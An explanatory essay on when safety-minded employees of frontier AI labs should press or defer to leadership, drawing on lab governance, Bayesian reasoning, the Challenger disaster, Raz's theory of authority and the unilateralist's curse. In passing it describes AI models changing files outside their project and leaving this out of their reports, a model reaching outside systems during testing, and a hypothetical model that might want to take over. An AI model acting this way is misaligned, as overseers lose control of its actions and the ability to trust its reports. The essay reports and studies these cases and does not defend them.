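# When safety-concerned employees of AI companies should press their leadership and when they should defer to it

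## What can an employee do when they think leadership is wrong?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. They employ many people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and some joined in the hope of making one less likely. Sooner or later, such an employee will disagree with the executives who run the lab (its leadership) about a decision that affects safety. The employee can defer, which means acting on leadership's judgement anyway, or use voice, which means trying to change the decision from inside. Voice becomes pressure when refusal has bad consequences for leadership, such as negative publicity or the loss of staff.

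Suppose a researcher tests a new model two weeks before its launch and finds that, in a small share of long tasks, it does things the user didn't authorise. For example, it changes files outside the project and leaves this out of its report. The researcher thinks the launch should wait. Leadership has seen the results and thinks the fault is mild and monitoring will catch the bad cases. Both sides may be sincere, and either could be right.

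OpenAI faced a broadly similar decision in September 2026 and chose to wait. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off, since OpenAI also wanted a model that keeps going when a task gets hard, and GPT-6.1 Astra did that better than earlier models. The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model* attributed the delay to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had raised. By that account, staff objected and leadership agreed. The researcher in the example has a harder case, because leadership has heard the objection and still plans to launch.

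### Who decides

At most companies, the board of directors chooses and oversees the chief executive, who runs the company. Frontier labs also have a safety framework, which is a published policy on the precautions the lab takes as its models become more dangerous, and someone inside the company who is responsible for applying it.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a safety committee of the board oversees these decisions. The group can recommend a launch, more testing or stronger protections, but leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once sat on the board committee, but the company announced in September 2024 that he had left it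 and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during testing. By November, the company required a safety review before a model could pass from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

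Under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may do as a result. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, five people with no financial stake in the company who select some of its directors. In 2023, the company explained in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust was eventually due to select a majority. A decision to proceed needs the approval of the board and the Trust only when it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other developers' systems create anyway.

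So at both companies executives decide when to launch, and a researcher's formal role is to give them information. Anthropic asks staff to criticize its risk reports, shows the unredacted text to at least 200 of them, and passes their comments to the decision-makers and then to the board and the Trust. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists escalation by employees as one of the ways the company detects safety incidents. Proposals to change that framework come from a list of senior offices that does not include ordinary researchers.

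These arrangements don't cover a researcher who thinks the launch in the example satisfies every rule but is still a mistake. Anthropic's reporting channel, which staff can use anonymously and with a promise of protection from retaliation, is for suspected breaches of the policy. Inside the company, the researcher can only make their case to leadership or, if they can reach them, to directors. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but that is a very drastic way to move a launch by a month.

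### The options, in order of force

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual terms for an employee's options in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members who see their firm, party or state getting worse can leave (exit) or complain and try to put things right (voice). Complaints carry more weight when the listener believes the speaker might leave, but if leaving is easy, the people best able to complain may leave first. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is the attachment that keeps members from leaving at once and so gives voice time to work. An employee who is loyal in this sense doesn't necessarily defer to leadership and may well be its most persistent critic.

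For an employee of a frontier lab, voice and exit break down into about eight steps.

| Option | What the researcher does | Who learns of it | Can the researcher undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private objection | Tells a manager or executive that the launch should wait | The people in the conversation | Yes, at little cost |
| Formal complaint | Files a report through the official channel | Whoever receives and investigates it, sometimes the board | Partly: the complaint can lapse, but a record stays |
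| Public statement | Criticises the decision under their own name | Everyone, rivals and regulators included | No, though a correction is possible |
| Open letter | Joins colleagues in a published demand | Everyone; leadership also learns who signed, unless they sign anonymously | A signatory can withdraw, but the public split remains |
| Threatened mass resignation | Joins colleagues in saying they will leave unless leadership gives way | Leadership, and usually the press soon after | Yes, until the deadline, at a price in credibility |
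| Resignation | Leaves, quietly or with an explanation | Colleagues, and the public if there is an explanation | Rarely: access to models and meetings ends |
| Disclosure to a regulator or the press | Hands over information about the model or the decision | The recipient, and later perhaps everyone | No |
| Covert resistance | Stays, and secretly slows or spoils the work | Nobody, unless someone finds out | The work may be repairable; trust, after discovery, probably is not |

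The order is rough, since a quiet resignation may trouble leadership far less than an open letter, and a confidential report to a regulator can be gentler than an angry post. But steps further down the list generally leave leadership with less control. After a private objection, leadership still controls both the decision and who knows about the dispute. A public statement removes its control over who knows. A threat of mass resignation means leadership risks losing many employees if it keeps to its decision, and disclosure to a regulator may bring in someone with the power to overrule it.

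For the researcher with two weeks until launch, the biggest step is probably from a formal complaint to a public statement. Before that, an executive can postpone the launch, give a technical reason, and lose nothing. Once the dispute is public, postponing looks like a defeat, and some leaders will resist it for that reason alone. There is still a case for going public early, because repeating a private objection that leadership has already rejected may achieve nothing.

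Several of the options on the list can count as whistleblowing. The word covers any disclosure of suspected danger or wrongdoing to someone with the power to act on it, so a report to a director and a report to a government agency can both qualify. Whether the law protects the employee depends on what they disclose and to whom.

Staff at AI companies have already used many of these options. Brookings' early 2025 commentary *Researchers United?* lists employees who opposed military contracts, who asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their own company, and who signed open letters for better whistleblower protection. In 2023 most of OpenAI's staff sided with an executive against the board, threatening to leave unless it brought back Altman, whom it had just dismissed. CBS News reported that in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI,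 publicly warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Covert resistance doesn't fit Hirschman's scheme well, because the employee has neither left nor spoken up. Leadership also cannot answer an objection it has never heard. A safety researcher's test results are useful only while leadership believes them. A researcher who covertly resists a launch by exaggerating a result gives executives a reason to discount the next warning, even an honest one from a colleague who knew nothing about the exaggeration.

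### Where leverage comes from

Leadership controls the budget, the computers and the launch date, but it has reason to listen to employees because it depends on people who are hard to replace. The Brookings commentary, written by a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, makes this case at length. An "accomplished AI technologist" once told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The commentary adds that the number has grown since, but that standout researchers earn $5 million a year or more and the necessary training takes years. A lab that loses such people cannot quickly replace them and may soon compete with them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and, later, Safe Superintelligence.

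Recruitment also gives employees leverage. They talk to candidates and help choose them, so a lab with a reputation for ignoring its safety researchers may struggle to hire more.

This is an investor's reading, based partly on private conversations and an anecdote, and it fits the most sought-after researchers better than employees in general. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 6,600 positions between them in 2025, and most of the people in them were not among the hundred, or few hundred, whose departure would stall a model. Other employees gain leverage by acting together, which is why the collective steps in the table exist. Even the most sought-after researchers have limited leverage, according to the commentary, because probably no single employee can stop a release, and when people resign in frustration, others take their places, often with similar ideas.

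Pay also weakens an employee's leverage. Labs pay their staff partly in shares that vest, which means employees own them only after working there for a further period. Those who leave early lose their unvested shares, and leadership knows this when it weighs a threat to resign. Pay can also affect employees' own judgment, since leadership's arguments are easier to find convincing when disagreeing would be expensive.

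Confidentiality also limits what an employee can disclose. The researcher may be free to say in public that the launch should wait but have no right to publish the test results behind that opinion. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement clauses, which are contractual bans on criticising the company, to keep current or former staff from raising safety concerns. That promise does not by itself release anyone from a duty to keep technical information secret. Without the evidence, outsiders have to weigh one person's word against the company's published assessment.

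An employee cannot consistently claim to be replaceable when judging their responsibility and irreplaceable when judging their influence. Employees who doubt the value of their work sometimes say that someone else would do it anyway. If that is right, threatening to leave gives them little influence. If the lab would miss them, the threat has force, but so does the worry that their daily work is speeding up something dangerous. The high pay in some roles suggests that skilled people are a real bottleneck there, which makes the second case more likely for employees in those roles.

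### Why the stakes differ from an ordinary firm's

The leaders of frontier labs have often already said that AI is dangerous, whereas an engineer who thinks a car is unsafe usually has to persuade management of the danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the industry to slow down, and Altman endorsed the idea, according to CBS News. Altman has also warned that companies lack adequate safeguards to control the most capable systems, as The Siasat Daily reported. Many influential people disagree, including Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia and speaks of "doomsday narratives", and President Trump, who has called the fear that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". But within a lab whose leaders accept the danger, disputes tend to be about a particular model at a particular time, and a researcher with fresh test results may know something an executive doesn't.

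Leaders of frontier labs can also argue, as a car maker hardly could, that their product is dangerous but they should go ahead because rivals will. Anthropic has built a version of this argument into its policy. It commits to delay a highly capable model as needed while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but the commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. (The company adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.) *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that the company can also use its risk reports to signal that the risk from the industry as a whole is unacceptably high while it proceeds. The argument may be correct, since a month's delay could make things worse if a more careless company would take the lead. But it is also convenient for any company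 to believe, and it can be used to excuse almost any launch.

A researcher who resigns over a catastrophic risk remains exposed to it and loses the chance to influence the company's decisions from inside. Resigning therefore gives them less relief than a customer gets from no longer buying a bad product. Hirschman used the term "public evils" for harms that reach members and former members of an organization alike. He saw that someone may therefore stay to keep such harms from getting worse.

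Some employees took the job to influence the lab from inside. One argument for working at a frontier lab is that some roles reduce risk directly, such as research on making models do what people intend, or security against theft. People who do this work inside a lab have access to stronger models, more computing power and the people who set policy. A careful lab can also set an example, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own in 2023. The argument against is that most jobs at a lab help it build more powerful systems sooner, whatever the employees' motives, which leaves everyone less time to make those systems safe. Pay and colleagues who believe in the lab's mission may also weaken the judgement that the employee came to contribute. Defenders reply that a responsible lab in the lead could keep a reckless one from taking its place,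 but this is true only if the lab really is more responsible.

Hoping to change a lab's decisions is a weak reason to join on its own, because objections often change nothing and sometimes backfire. How much an employee needs to win such disputes depends on the job. An engineer who protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft does useful work under almost any leadership, so the job is still worth doing after a lost argument about a launch date. Someone who trains larger models, or sells them, does good only if leadership deserves the help, so a serious disagreement over a launch is also evidence about whether they should have the job at all.

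## What does an employee need to know to second-guess leadership?

A researcher who wants to postpone a model's launch has read the records of the model changing files without permission. The executive who wants to go ahead has perhaps read a two-page summary, but knows how a delay would affect the company and which other teams it would hurt. Each has private information, meaning relevant facts that the other lacks. The researcher doesn't know leadership's facts, but can often work out what kind of facts they would have to be and whether they could change the right decision.

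### What each side can see

Leadership knows about the company's finances, legal advice and talks with governments. An executive may know that a regulator has already looked into a fault that worries an employee, or that a month's delay would break a contract whose income pays for the safety team's computers. Executives often can't share this information, because officials spoke in confidence or because legal advice can lose its protection once it circulates. Leadership also hears from every team, so it learns about conflicts between teams that no single team would notice.

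Rohin Shah, who heads the team working on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, described how safety can conflict with a model's other requirements in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Google's main AI model, Gemini, is a single set of weights running on a single system. It has to meet perhaps 100 requirements, including following instructions, behaving safely, answering quickly and speaking many languages. These interact, so a change to the training that improves safety can disturb several of the others in ways nobody foresaw. A safety researcher with an apparently easy fix may not know that the fix makes the model slower or worse in Hindi.

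Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Shah in December 2025, asked whether this makes it hard to react quickly to a new safety problem. Shah said it does to some extent, but the company can also put filters around the model, which are much easier to update because that doesn't require changing the model's weights. Filters can't solve everything. Shah advises people who want a lab to change something to spell out exactly what the lab should do and why its other requirements won't suffer.

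Shah is describing his own employer, and "it's complicated" is an easy excuse for doing nothing. But an employee can test this excuse. If a manager says that a fix would break something else, the employee can ask whether anyone has tried it and what broke. If nobody has tried it, the manager is also guessing about what the fix would do.

Staff see the raw test results, the incidents, the shortcuts, and whether people follow the written procedures. Shah told 80,000 Hours that because launch dates matter a great deal at a company, requiring tests before launch gives everyone a strong reason to make the tests quick. His team can ask for more time, within limits, and he thinks it could probably do better tests with more. An executive who reads that a model passed its tests may not learn how much the testers had to leave out.

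This knowledge affects a decision only if someone passes it on. Shah's team advises but has no veto. When he thinks something is wrong, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, who co-leads the later stages of Gemini's training. If she agrees, she takes a recommendation against the launch one level higher. So each person in the chain has to find the warning convincing and repeat it without softening it.

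### What the dispute is about

Some disputes are about technical facts, such as how often the model acts without permission and whether monitoring will catch it. The people who ran the tests usually know most about this, and leadership's knowledge of finances and government contacts isn't relevant. Leadership's experience with earlier models may not help much either. Shah thinks a lab can often infer what a new model is able to do from the previous one, because abilities grow fairly smoothly, but that small changes late in training can greatly alter a model's tendency to misbehave. The fault in the example is of this second kind, so an executive can't dismiss the new results just because the last model was fine.

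Leadership has more of an advantage in disputes about strategy. Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on preparing for risks from advanced AI and is married to its president, discussed an extreme case in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025). Suppose a company has a model that might be able to take over the world and might want to, but nobody is sure. Speaking for himself, he said the big question would be what a pause could achieve, since other companies and governments might take the warning seriously or might laugh and carry on. He called this a political judgement and said he would ask the policy team and people with contacts at other companies. Most researchers have few such contacts. But even an executive who has spoken to every rival is guessing at what they will do, so leadership probably has less of an advantage in predicting what will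 happen than in knowing the facts.

An employee and leadership who agree on the facts and the likely consequences may still disagree about values, such as how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it, and for what benefit. Private information matters least in this kind of disagreement. Karnofsky suspects that some people in AI would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history. An employee can find that monstrous without seeing the company's accounts. Leadership has the authority to decide such questions for the company, but running a company doesn't make anyone an expert on them.

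Disputes about honesty and rule-keeping depend heavily on private information, which staff often hold. If a company publicly reports that its monitoring catches every serious case, and a researcher's tests show that it misses a third of them, the report is false regardless of what leadership knows about rivals or revenue. Leadership may know something relevant, such as a later test or a lawyer's reading of an ambiguous rule, so the researcher should ask. But replying "we had good reasons", as leadership might in a dispute about strategy, doesn't answer a charge of having misled people.

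Most real disagreements mix these. The researcher may start by arguing that the fault is common, then find that the executive accepts the numbers but is worried about a competitor. Noticing this shift matters because knowing the test results better than anyone else in the room doesn't qualify the researcher to judge the competitor.

### How much leadership's approval should count

Suppose an employee is 70% sure that a decision is unsound before hearing what leadership thinks. Leadership then approves it. The employee believes leadership approves 90% of sound decisions and 40% of unsound ones. How sure should they now be that the decision is unsound?

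Take 100 decisions that look like this one to the employee. If the 70% is well founded, 70 of them are unsound, and leadership approves 28 of those. The other 30 are sound, and leadership approves 27. That makes 55 approvals, of which 28 are mistakes, so the employee's confidence should fall from 70% to about 51%. Written as a formula (Bayes' rule):

P(wrong, given approval) = (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.51

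The result depends heavily on how often leadership lets a mistake through.

| Share of unsound decisions that leadership approves | Employee's confidence that this decision is wrong, after approval |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 21% |
| 40% | about 51% |
| 80% | about 67% |
| 90% | 70% |

In the last row, leadership approves unsound decisions as often as sound ones, so its approval should not change the employee's view. Leadership's choice is evidence that a decision is sound only to the extent that leadership would have chosen differently if it were unsound. The executives' intelligence and experience don't make their choice better evidence if they would have launched regardless.

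The employee needs examples of leadership refusing to launch a product. OpenAI's choice to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is one, but a single refusal is weak evidence, and a company that stops a launch over one kind of fault may go ahead despite another. It also matters whether the decision-makers heard the objection, because an executive who never saw the test results would have approved the launch whatever they showed.

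The 70% is open to the same doubt. If employees who feel 70% sure are right only half the time, the calculation should start from 50%. With the original 90% and 40%, leadership's approval then lowers the chance that they're right to about 31%. Nobody at a lab has a long, clean record of either side's errors, so these numbers are rough guesses. They also don't settle what to do, since a 31% chance of a grave mistake can be reason enough to wait a month.

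### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA against launching Challenger in the cold forecast for the next morning. NASA launched it anyway, and all seven people on board died. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, traced it to a joint in the right-hand booster, where the seals meant to hold back hot gas had failed.

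The seals were rubber rings, called O-rings, and rubber stiffens in the cold. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing with a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F. Boisjoly had found jet-black grease between them afterwards, a sign that gas had got past the first ring. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F, according to testimony to the Presidential Commission.

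Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, objected during a long conference call. They argued that temperature might not be the cause, since gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage on the cold flight was much worse, but he couldn't quantify his concern when they asked. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said the recommendation appalled him, but added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. He could also cite tests in which a ring had worked at 30°F. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* (February 1986) reported that NASA officials later defended their response by saying the engineers'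 data "didn't hold together".

Thiokol's people left the call for a planned five minutes but were away for about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that they were making no progress. Boisjoly testified that a senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol rejoined the call in favour of launching. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

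Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, he and his colleagues tried to prove that the motor would fail, and couldn't. He realised only days later that the burden of proof had shifted. The researcher at the AI lab, who can't prove that the model will do harm, should check whether anyone has shown that it won't.

Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, decided not to take the argument to the officials with the final say. The head of space flight at NASA headquarters, the shuttle programme manager and the launch director all told the commission that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections, and the launch director said he wouldn't have launched if he'd had the information about temperature. Because they didn't know of the objections, they would have approved the flight whether or not the seals were safe. Their approval was therefore no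 evidence about the seals, and an engineer had no reason to be reassured by it.

For a year, warnings had been getting weaker as they moved up the chain of command. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page briefing at Marshall listed temperature as a concern. The Presidential Commission found that this had been reduced to a single chart by the top-level review, which described the risk as acceptable and didn't mention temperature. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager who began one memo about the seals with the word "HELP!", thought the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals. Asked whether he had told anyone this, he said, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

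The engineers deserve less credit than they usually get, because they had the decisive facts and hadn't put them together. Participants in that night's discussion compared only the flights with damaged seals, which were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Presidential Commission added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made that comparison, although they already had the records and it would have met Marshall's main objection. A researcher who shows an executive only a folder of alarming failures is making the same mistake. The executive also needs to see how many tasks went well and what the failures had in common.

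Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. Each time a shuttle came back safely with damaged seals, managers took it as a reason to worry less about the next flight. Leaders of an AI lab who have launched several models over objections without disaster can make the same mistake. So can an employee estimating how often those leaders approve bad decisions, because a launch without a disaster may have been lucky rather than sound.

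The Challenger disaster is good evidence that technical staff can be right when their managers overrule them, but poor evidence of how often they are, because presidential commissions don't investigate launches that cautious engineers delayed unnecessarily. Boisjoly never disputed that managers may hear an engineer out and then decide, but the managers above Reinartz never heard the engineers' objections.

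### What bends each side's judgement

Employees and executives can also misread the facts they do have, most obviously because they have money at stake. If a delay takes 1% off the company's share price, a researcher with $2 million in shares loses $20,000, and an executive with a hundred times as many shares loses $2 million. If the company stopped building such models altogether, both could lose most of what they own. An employee may sincerely say they never think about their shares when they argue for a costly precaution, but people don't notice everything that sways them, so this is weak evidence that the shares have no effect.

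Colleagues may influence an employee's judgment more than shares do. Someone whose friends nearly all work at the lab, and who likes knowing things first, has a lot to lose by deciding that the company is doing harm. Inside a safety team, social pressure can have the opposite effect, because people earn respect for spotting a danger and may look complacent if they call it minor.

Alarm can also spread without new evidence. If one researcher posts a disturbing result and ten colleagues pass it on, an eleventh hears about it from ten worried people, but there is still only one result. Before treating ten objections as ten pieces of evidence, the eleventh should find out how many of the objectors looked at the data themselves. This matters more when any of them could go public alone, because the one who does may be the one who has misread the result most badly. Executives have the same problem.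 If five vice presidents have read the same summary, their agreement on the facts should count as roughly one opinion.

Leaders' judgment is distorted in ways that ordinary staff mostly escape. Executives have promised dates to customers and investors, and many of the people who report to them would rather not bring bad news. Shah, however, attributes bias to company insiders in general. He would like outside evaluators to have good access to the labs, and trusts them more than firm promises by the companies, partly because they would be free of some of the pressures on people inside.

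Both sides can guard a little against motivated reasoning by writing down in advance what result would change their minds. Suppose a researcher and an executive agree before the tests that unauthorised actions in 1% of long tasks would justify a delay. If the tests find 0.2%, the researcher will find it harder to argue that this rate is intolerable, and if they find 3%, the executive will find it harder to explain the result away.

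### Judging a company and judging a decision

Even though private information matters this much, Karnofsky thinks people outside a lab's leadership can still judge the lab. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested to him that people who join Anthropic are better placed to judge it because they can watch it make decisions. "I don't think you need to be inside," Karnofsky replied, since the news contains plenty of information. He would look at everything a company has done, say 20 decisions, compare the company with its competitors, and give more weight to its leaders' decisions than to how they talk. He warns against basing trust on any single promise or governance arrangement. People who can't make such an overall judgement can decline to trust any AI company.

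Karnofsky bases his confidence on more than the news. He says he knows Anthropic's founders extremely well and isn't a neutral party, and his marriage gives him a large financial stake in the company. But the argument doesn't depend on him. The facts that outsiders lack about any one decision may partly cancel out over 20 decisions, and if a company always has a secret good reason for the profitable choice, it starts to look as if it prefers profit.

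They don't cancel out in a single decision. In January 1986, a careful newspaper reader would have known about 24 successful shuttle flights but had no way of knowing about the seals. Karnofsky likewise wanted to consult people with inside knowledge before making up his mind about pausing. Public information is more useful when the dispute is about values, or when a company's published report contradicts its published policy, since anyone can read both.

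When leadership approves a particular launch, the public record can still help an employee estimate how often leadership lets bad decisions through, and so how much weight to give its approval. Whether this launch is a bad decision depends on the test results and on whether the people who approved it have read them.

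## When is it reasonable to leave the judgement to leadership?

It can take days to find out what the tests for a launch showed and whether the people who approved it had read the results. A lab might make 150 decisions a year that affect safety, and a researcher who spent two days understanding each one would need 300 days, which is more than a working year. So nearly every employee delegates some kinds of questions to leadership, though many drift into this instead of deciding in advance which ones to delegate.

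### What delegation is good for

A researcher who spends the spring arguing about prices and data-centre contracts isn't investigating why the model hides its changes, and probably argues about contracts badly. But this supports deferring to leadership only on the work it specialises in. By the same reasoning, executives should leave test design to researchers.

Employees can also lose credibility by objecting too often. A manager who has read 40 objections from one researcher this year will probably skim the next one, even if it's the one that matters. Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which explains why he took a job there helping to design the character of its model, Claude. He thinks the company's warnings may be unusually credible, so it should use its "crying danger" points wisely.

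Some plans only work if everyone follows them. Suppose a lab has enough people to secure its model weights this quarter or to build better monitoring, but not both, and the safety staff are evenly split. If each half works on what it prefers, the lab may end up with security that a thief can still get past and monitoring that misses half the serious cases. Either plan might have been better than both half done, so someone has to choose, and the people who preferred the other plan have to go along with the decision.

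Leaving the judgement to leadership can also make an employee someone leadership confides in. An executive who is privately wondering whether to postpone a launch will want a frank opinion from someone who understands the tests, and she will probably ask a researcher who has kept earlier conversations private. That researcher hears about the decision while it is still easy to change. But the researcher may become unwilling to object for fear of losing this access. If they hold back each time to save their influence for a later decision, they may never use it. After a year of such conversations, they should be able to name a decision that their advice changed.

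### Raz's test

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a leader normally has authority over people who would act better on their own reasons by following the leader's instructions than by weighing those reasons themselves (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Authority*, 2004). Raz mainly had governments in mind, and he thought much of their claim to authority came from their ability to coordinate people. Someone who knows that their knowledge is limited and their judgement may be biased can see that another person might be better at deciding when everyone should act together.

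Whether it is reasonable to defer to leadership depends on the employee's own reasons. For a researcher who took the job to make AI less dangerous, it is reasonable if following leadership makes them better at that. An executive who knows far more than the researcher about selling models may be no better at judging when a model is safe to sell.

Whether it is reasonable to defer also depends on the person and the subject. A new engineer who has never tested a model may do best to defer to the head of safety on nearly everything. The head of safety has much less reason to defer to the chief executive on the same questions, but might still leave dealings with regulators to the chief executive.

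An instruction with authority in Raz's sense replaces the follower's own weighing of at least some reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a manager assigns a task, and the employee should stop asking whether another task would be more efficient. But the manager's authority may not cover the objection that the task is dangerous or immoral. Though that exception rarely matters at most companies, many of the most important disputes at a frontier lab are about danger, so the fact that leadership is in charge doesn't settle them.

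Critics have objected that it can't be rational to ignore the facts of a case just because someone gave an instruction. Raz answered that people should look for clear exceptions and otherwise comply, because reconsidering every case would defeat the purpose of deferring. On this basis, a researcher can leave launch dates to leadership and still object if they find that a model deletes customers' files.

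Raz added that, on the question at hand, acting well has to matter more than deciding for oneself. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about water toys loses nothing by obeying. A researcher who obeys leadership by signing a safety report that the researcher thinks is misleading loses much more. Even if leadership usually judges such reports better, readers take the signature to mean that the researcher believes the report.

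Raz also thought that followers must be able to know that a leader passes the test, since otherwise they obey the right leader only by luck. Placani doubts that people can always know this, partly because it may be unclear whether following the leader has improved their decisions. The problem is severe at AI labs, because staff can compare last year's revenue forecast with the actual revenue but have no record of AI catastrophes against which to check leadership's judgement. They have to check leadership's smaller judgements instead, such as whether a fault it called mild turned out to be mild.

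Raz acknowledged in *The Problem of Authority* that many people found his account implausible. In one difficult case, George opposes the Nazis but agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because anyone else would run it better. Following their orders serves his own aim of slowing production, so the Nazis seem to pass Raz's test, though they plainly have no authority over him. The philosopher Nathan Adams suggests that a leader must also be trustworthy and accept responsibility for the power to give instructions. Someone who joins a lab they distrust in order to limit the damage may likewise have good reasons to follow instructions without owing leadership any trust.

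### When any one person can act alone

Suppose 20 people at a lab have seen some alarming test results, and any of them could leak the results to the press. Suppose also that a leak would do more harm than good, perhaps because the results show how to make the model misbehave. Each of the 20 has a 5% chance of wrongly judging the leak justified, independently of the others. The chance that all of them judge correctly is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. So the chance that at least one of them leaks is about 64%:

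1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 0.64

With 100 people it would be over 99%. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises even if everyone is well-meaning and careful, because the person who acts is the one who thinks most highly of the idea. Similarly, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since nobody else there thought the item was worth that price.

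Bostrom and colleagues also calculated how much more cautious each person should be. In their model, each person's estimate of an act's value is the true value plus a random error, and good and bad acts are equally common. If only one person can act, they should do so whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only when their estimate is above 0.54 times the typical size of an error. With four people, the threshold rises to the full size of a typical error. A researcher who is thinking of leaking should therefore ask what it would mean if 19 colleagues had seen the same results and all decided to keep quiet.

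The paper's simplest remedy is for people to share their evidence and arguments before anyone acts. This doesn't always produce agreement, and it may be impossible if the dispute is about whether to share the information. Each person can also assume they are the most enthusiastic in the group and lower their estimate of the value of acting, as a careful bidder does at an auction. Or people can keep their own opinion but let someone else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They might follow an existing law or institution, or hold a majority vote. If they can't communicate, they can imagine how a vote would go.

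Even a rule that the tallest person decides would lift the unilateralist's curse, because the tallest person is unlikely to be the group member most enthusiastic about acting. Leaving the decision to a chief executive works for the same reason, however wise or foolish the chief executive is. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that the tallest-person rule gives no protection against that person's own errors and biases, and in their model a majority vote comes close to the best possible result. The curse is therefore a good argument against acting alone but a much weaker one for leaving the decision to leadership in particular.

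The 20 people could instead agree not to leak unless at least three of them independently conclude that it is right. That would cut the chance of the harmful leak from 64% to about 8%, but it would also stop some justified leaks. If a leak is right but each person has only a 10% chance of realising it, the rule cuts the chance that it happens from 88% to 32%.

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, may have been a case of this kind. Bostrom and colleagues presume that most of his peers with access to the documents would have opposed the leak. They admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle, but answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that an imagined vote could include outsiders. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up this admission in its reply. Bostrom and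 colleagues also allow that where other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, the curse may bring the number of such acts closer to the right level. Lab employees have confidentiality agreements, valuable shares and friends at work, so they may already act alone less often than their judgement would suggest.

The unilateralist's curse applies to labs as well as to their staff. If five labs could each launch a dangerous kind of model, the lab that thinks the danger is smallest is likely to launch first. Deferring to leadership within each lab doesn't reduce this risk, but arguing for a delay within the most optimistic lab can. The curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block a launch. If each of 20 employees could secretly sabotage a launch, good launches would fail too often, because one employee who overestimated the danger would be enough to stop them.

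### Why a petition is different

Whether a document leaks depends on the most extreme member of a group, because a single mistaken employee can leak it. That employee can't produce a petition with 60 signatures alone. The case for trusting large groups goes back to the jury theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose 101 employees vote on whether a launch should wait, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because the outcome depends on the middle of the group and the mistakes largely cancel out.

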